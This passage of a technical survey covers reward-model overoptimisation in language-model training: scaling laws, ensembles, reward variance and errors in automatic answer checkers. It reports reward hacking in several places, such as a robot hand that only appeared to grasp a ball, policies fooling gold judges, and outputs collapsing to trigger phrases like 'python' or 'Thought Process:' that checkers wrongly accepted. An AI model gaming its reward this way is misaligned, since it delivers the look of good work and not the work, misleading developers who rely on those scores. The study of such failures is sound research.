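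This recombination is impossible in ordinary text generation. The state is all the text so far, so only one route leads to each state, and the last state contains the whole response. Jia and colleagues note that the coverage coefficient then essentially becomes the one for whole trajectories, which can grow exponentially with length. Their result helps more in robotics, where different movements can lead to the same position. Even there, "nearly as informative" holds only up to powers of H, the number of steps. For a given accuracy, the bound requires data in proportion to H³, so ten times as many steps could require a thousand times the data.

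*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a more moderate gap between step labels and outcome labels. On reasoning chains of 20 steps, step labels needed about 6.7 times fewer examples, and the paper gives a ratio of 21.7 for 100 steps. Both ratios equal the number of steps divided by its natural logarithm. A gap of this size is compatible with Jia and colleagues' theorem, which rules out only an exponential gap under good coverage.

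When the model can resume from any point, a developer can also turn outcomes into step rewards by sampling completions from each step. Jia and colleagues show that the advantage function of any fixed policy μ is a valid step reward. In text generation, the next state is deterministic and only the last token earns a reward, so the advantage of each earlier step is V^μ(s′) − V^μ(s). This is potential-based shaping with V^μ as the potential, so the step rewards add up to the final reward minus a constant, and the optimal policy doesn't change.

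Summing μ's action values instead can change which policy is best. For example, a correct one-step answer earns 1, while ten steps that each leave a 50% chance of success earn 5. Estimated advantages avoid this problem, but their errors still add up. Jia and colleagues bound the resulting regret by 2H√(C · ε), where ε is the average squared error per step and C now covers every possible policy.

### Token rewards from a teacher

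On-policy distillation gives every token a reward without fitting a reward model or a critic. A small student model writes responses, and a stronger teacher model computes how probable each of the student's tokens would have been in the same place. Training then minimises the KL divergence of the student from the teacher on the student's own text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An RL View of OPD*, show that this is the same as maximising a KL-penalised reward with β = 1, where each token earns

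log(π_teacher / π_ref)

for any fixed reference policy. The reference policy cancels, which leaves log(π_teacher/π_student) as the training signal. A token to which the student gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher 0.1 gets −1.61. If the teacher gave it 0.9, it gets +0.59.

The usual implementation credits each token with this number alone, so it does no bootstrapping but ignores how the token affects later text. The reward has no fitting error, but it measures agreement with the teacher, so the student also earns reward for repeating the teacher's mistakes.

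Because the teacher can score any text, the student can also learn from responses it generated earlier in training. Li, Yang and colleagues replaced the policy gradient with a regression that matches the student's log-probabilities to the teacher's, plus a bonus for varied output. Across three pairs of Qwen3 models and six maths benchmarks, average accuracy was 1.59 percentage points higher than with existing distillation methods. A version that reused old responses matched ordinary on-policy distillation using only the first quarter of the response batches.

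## How far can a language model be optimised against a reward model?

The KL divergence at which further optimisation starts to do harm depends on coverage and on the reward model's errors. Because developers usually know neither, researchers have looked for this threshold by experiment. Finding it with human judges would take a great many labels, so most experiments replace the judges with a second reward model.

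### A large reward model in place of people

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a language model against each of these proxy reward models and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

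The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. With d = √KL, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. For best-of-N, Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence as log N − (N−1)/N, which is 5.9 at N = 1,000. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 near N = 1,400 and still be 1.16 at N = 60,000, so the gain can decline slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and it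 correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000.

Independent noise with light tails would not make the gold score fall, as an earlier section showed. If the noise and the gold score are both normally distributed with equal variance, on average half of any gain in proxy score is also a gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data but stop being better beyond some length, while the proxy keeps giving longer answers higher scores.

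Larger proxies had a smaller b. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its performance peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, so a safe KL limit for one method does not apply to the other.

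Methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for response length did not remove the decline in win rates. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* describes the same pattern in ordinary training runs, where the training reward keeps rising while other evaluations peak and then decline.

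### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias derived one from a simple model in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). In the model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses suit any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget of K.

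1. The M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about m = 2pM suit a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so the policy cannot do better on average than to pick the best of these m.
2. For any t > 0, e^(t · maximum) is at most the sum of e^(t · reward) over the m responses, measuring rewards from their mean. That sum averages m · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t shows that the expected maximum is at most log(m)/t + tσ²/2. The best choice of t makes this σ√(2 log m).
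3. A similar argument for the KL budget gives K/t + tσ²/2, and therefore a limit of σ√(2K). This is because K units of divergence are about enough to pick the best of e^K responses.

Together, and with a small correction for prompts that no compared response suits, these steps give

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The same limit holds when the labels are noisy. One way to get close to it is to compare every pair among √(2M) responses, which ranks them all, and then choose from that ranking. This comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and pM are large.

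Ten times more comparisons therefore help little. Increasing M from 30,000 to 300,000 raises √(log M) from 3.21 to 3.55, or 11%, and increasing it to 3 million adds another 9%. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in step with log(pM). Ten times the data then justifies about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which for best-of-N means about ten times as many samples. The rule doesn't determine the initial budget, because p is unknown.

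They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training data came from 1,000 prompts with 300 pairs of responses each, and they increased M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each proxy they measured the highest gold score that best-of-N reached on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192. A constant plus a multiple of √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. The fit was about as good when they replaced best-of-N with exponential weighting, which approximates the optimal policy under a KL penalty. When noise changed a third of the labels, the formula explained 95% to 96% of the variation.

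The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, which explained only 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy. √(log M) and log M are harder to tell apart because their curves have nearly the same shape over the range of the experiment, where √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest proxy the two fit almost equally well, and with noisy labels log M fit slightly better. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(log M) fit significantly better.

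The theory also predicts that the gain levels off, whereas in the experiments it falls. In the proof, the reward model scores each response by its expected true reward given the data, so a larger KL budget can never lower the expected true reward. Trained reward models lack this property, so the fall in the experiments comes from errors that the theory leaves out. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual policy training to future work.

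### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model measures how far the proxy departs from the labels, but not how far the labels depart from what people want. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot hand trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it. If human labels reward good appearances, a gold model trained on them will too, and this kind of deception will raise the gold score.

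The gold model's errors also count as truth. The proxy may share these errors, since both are language models and the gold model supplies the proxy's labels. A policy that exploits a shared error raises both scores, so people might see quality decline before the gold score falls. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes such a case. Policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write outputs that also fooled the gold judge, and reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark.

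A gold model is also more consistent than people. It gives every response one score, so its preferences cannot form a cycle, and its scores don't vary as different annotators' judgements can. The experiments show the shape of overoptimisation against a fixed standard, but a developer cannot use them to determine what KL divergence is safe when the standard is human preferences.

### Maths questions with known answers

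Questions with known answers avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues, whose theorems on best-of-N appear in an earlier section, tested best-of-N on the GSM8K maths problems. They drew about 20,000 responses per question and selected among them with each of four reward models. With the smallest reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased, while the reward model's score kept rising. With their pessimistic method, which limits how much any response's probability can grow, accuracy rose and then levelled off.

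The table gives the change in accuracy, in percent, relative to Phi-3-Mini, the small language model that wrote the responses. Best-of-N used 8,192 samples. The margins of error are about 1.

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | Pessimistic method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | +0.9 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +12.4 |

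The pessimistic method prevented a loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. On two other benchmarks, most of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best penalty strength but kept N fixed at a large value. They suspect that the differences are small because of the task, since in their theory a well-chosen N is nearly optimal when every answer is either right or wrong.

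### Penalties, ensembles and new labels

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked like early stopping. Compared with an unpenalised run stopped at the same KL divergence, a penalised run had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a crude measure of risk, since a small, targeted change can alter behaviour greatly while some large changes affect neither score.

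The choice of reference policy matters too. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, replaced the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output. Apart from an adjustment for length, this bonus is a KL penalty whose reference policy gives every text the same probability, so it does nothing to keep the policy near sensible text. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise posts. At a learning rate where KL-penalised training was stable, the bonus led to overoptimisation. At lower rates, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still did worse than before training, whatever the size of the bonus. The smallest model improved, but did equally well without the bonus. Each result comes from a single run, which may explain why the middle-sized model did worst.

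An ensemble averages several reward models or takes a cautious combination of their scores, such as the minimum. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors average to zero across training runs, the true reward of a policy optimised against n of them approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n. But errors that all the models share do not average out. If each model's error has variance s² and any two errors have correlation c, the variance of the average error is

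s² · (c + (1 − c)/n)

With c = 0.44, nine models halve the variance, as two independent ones would, and no number of models brings it below 44% of a single model's variance. One study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found a similar result for nine leading AI judges, which together were equivalent to about two independent votes.

The experiments are consistent with this. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that cautious ensembles can substantially reduce overoptimisation, especially when labels are noisy. Ensembles work better when their members differ from pretraining onwards than when they differ only in fine-tuning. Even then, some failures remain because every member makes them. Ensembles need fewer resources if their members share most of their weights. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), such ensembles resisted reward hacking better when their members had separate small adapters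 throughout the network than when they differed only in the final layer.

Collecting new labels during training addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model then learns about the responses that the policy now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula. If the developer refreshes the reward model so that k stages each cover a distance of d/k, the total gain is

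k · (d/k) · (a − b · log(d/k)) = d · (a − b · log d) + b · d · log k

At the distance where a single run peaks, its gain is b · d. Three stages would add 1.1 times that gain, more than doubling it. This prediction, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that a and b stay the same in every stage and that distances add up. It must fail for very short stages, where the formula's slope becomes infinite. Refreshing also leaves a unchanged, so it does not recover what the policy loses to independent noise.

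### Accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a policy can still improve very slowly when trained with an accurate reward model. Suppose a policy gives one response with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The policy gradient with respect to the difference between their log-probabilities is q(1 − q) times the difference between their scores. If the reward model ranks the two correctly but their scores differ by 0.01 instead of 1, the gradient is a hundred times smaller.

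The general measure is reward variance, the variance of the scores across the current policy's responses. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so dividing the variance by 1,000 multiplies the lower bound by ten. The bound applies to improvement in the true reward as well as the learned one. In best-of-N, only the order of the scores matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice there.

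They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from an existing dataset, and made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The table shows three of the five mixtures, with all scores on a common scale.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
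| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy's responses only | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Dataset's responses only | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Compressed true scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the learned models even beat training on the true scores. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but to raise the true reward slowly, so they do not show that accuracy is harmful in general. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under learned models and could fall.

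High variance doesn't help if the scores are wrong. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own score, but not in true reward. Reward models that were accurate on the dataset but not on the policy's responses were poor for training and tended to cause reward hacking. This is further evidence for labelling the policy's own outputs. Since variance depends on the policy, the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

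### Automatic checkers

For maths and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that compares the final answer with a key or runs the code against tests. Such checkers make errors too. A false negative rejects a correct response, and a false positive accepts a wrong one. If these happen at random with rates FN and FP, a correct response earns 1 − FN on average and a wrong one earns FP. The difference is

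J = 1 − FP − FN

Methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average reward, so learning depends only on J, the rate at which the reward model accepts correct answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, J is 0.7, and the training signal is weaker but still favours correct answers. At J = 0 the reward doesn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and below 0 training favours wrong answers.

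Gupta and Joshi report that experiments mostly support this. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, the score of a model with 7 billion parameters still rose from 5% to 72% on a maths benchmark, compared with 76% without errors. But another model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, where J is 0.4. Random errors can also lower the final accuracy when the training budget is fixed or training includes a KL penalty. At the same J, false positives did more damage than false negatives.

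Most errors made by rule-based answer checkers are false negatives, because the checkers fail to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format. In one audit, 38.5% of 226,000 rejected responses were correct. Repairing such errors raised the final score in one training study from 51.8 to 54.5. Models can also adapt to these errors, for instance by learning the format that the checker accepts.

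False positives are more dangerous when the policy can learn to produce them. Egashira, Vero and Dekoninck (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to the checker for simple arithmetic tasks. In Gupta and Joshi's account of the results, accuracy was 85.6% with a correct checker, but fell to 0.6% when the checker accepted any response containing the word "python" and levelled off at 64.3% when it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly". A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause this harm, because it added too little to the expected reward. Egashira and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the pattern of errors, not the overall error rate. This matches the theory of coverage, in which a rare response with too high a score barely affects the average error but can come to dominate the policy's output.

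Language models used as judges have weaknesses of this kind even when nobody plants them. In one study, 94% of a policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as a correct answer. In another, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses.

Some false positives do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), Gupta and Joshi studied the errors of an existing set of code tests instead of artificial errors. They report that these errors inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and did not become more common over 800 training steps. Even a checker that never misjudges an answer can reward bad reasoning, because a lucky guess with invented reasoning earns the same reward as a valid solution, as Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

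Benchmark gains are weak evidence that a checker works. Random rewards, for which J is 0, raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. One explanation is that the model had seen the questions before. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete the text of 55% of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 4%. In the survey, 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model.

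The remedies for exploitable false positives resemble those for reward models. Egashira and colleagues also used a perfect checker at regular intervals in their experiments. When they used it every ten steps, training that had previously plateaued was only delayed. To prevent collapse, they had to use it every second step, and even then the policy still produced the trigger. In the study with the empty responses, retraining the judge on the inputs that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search then found other inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.
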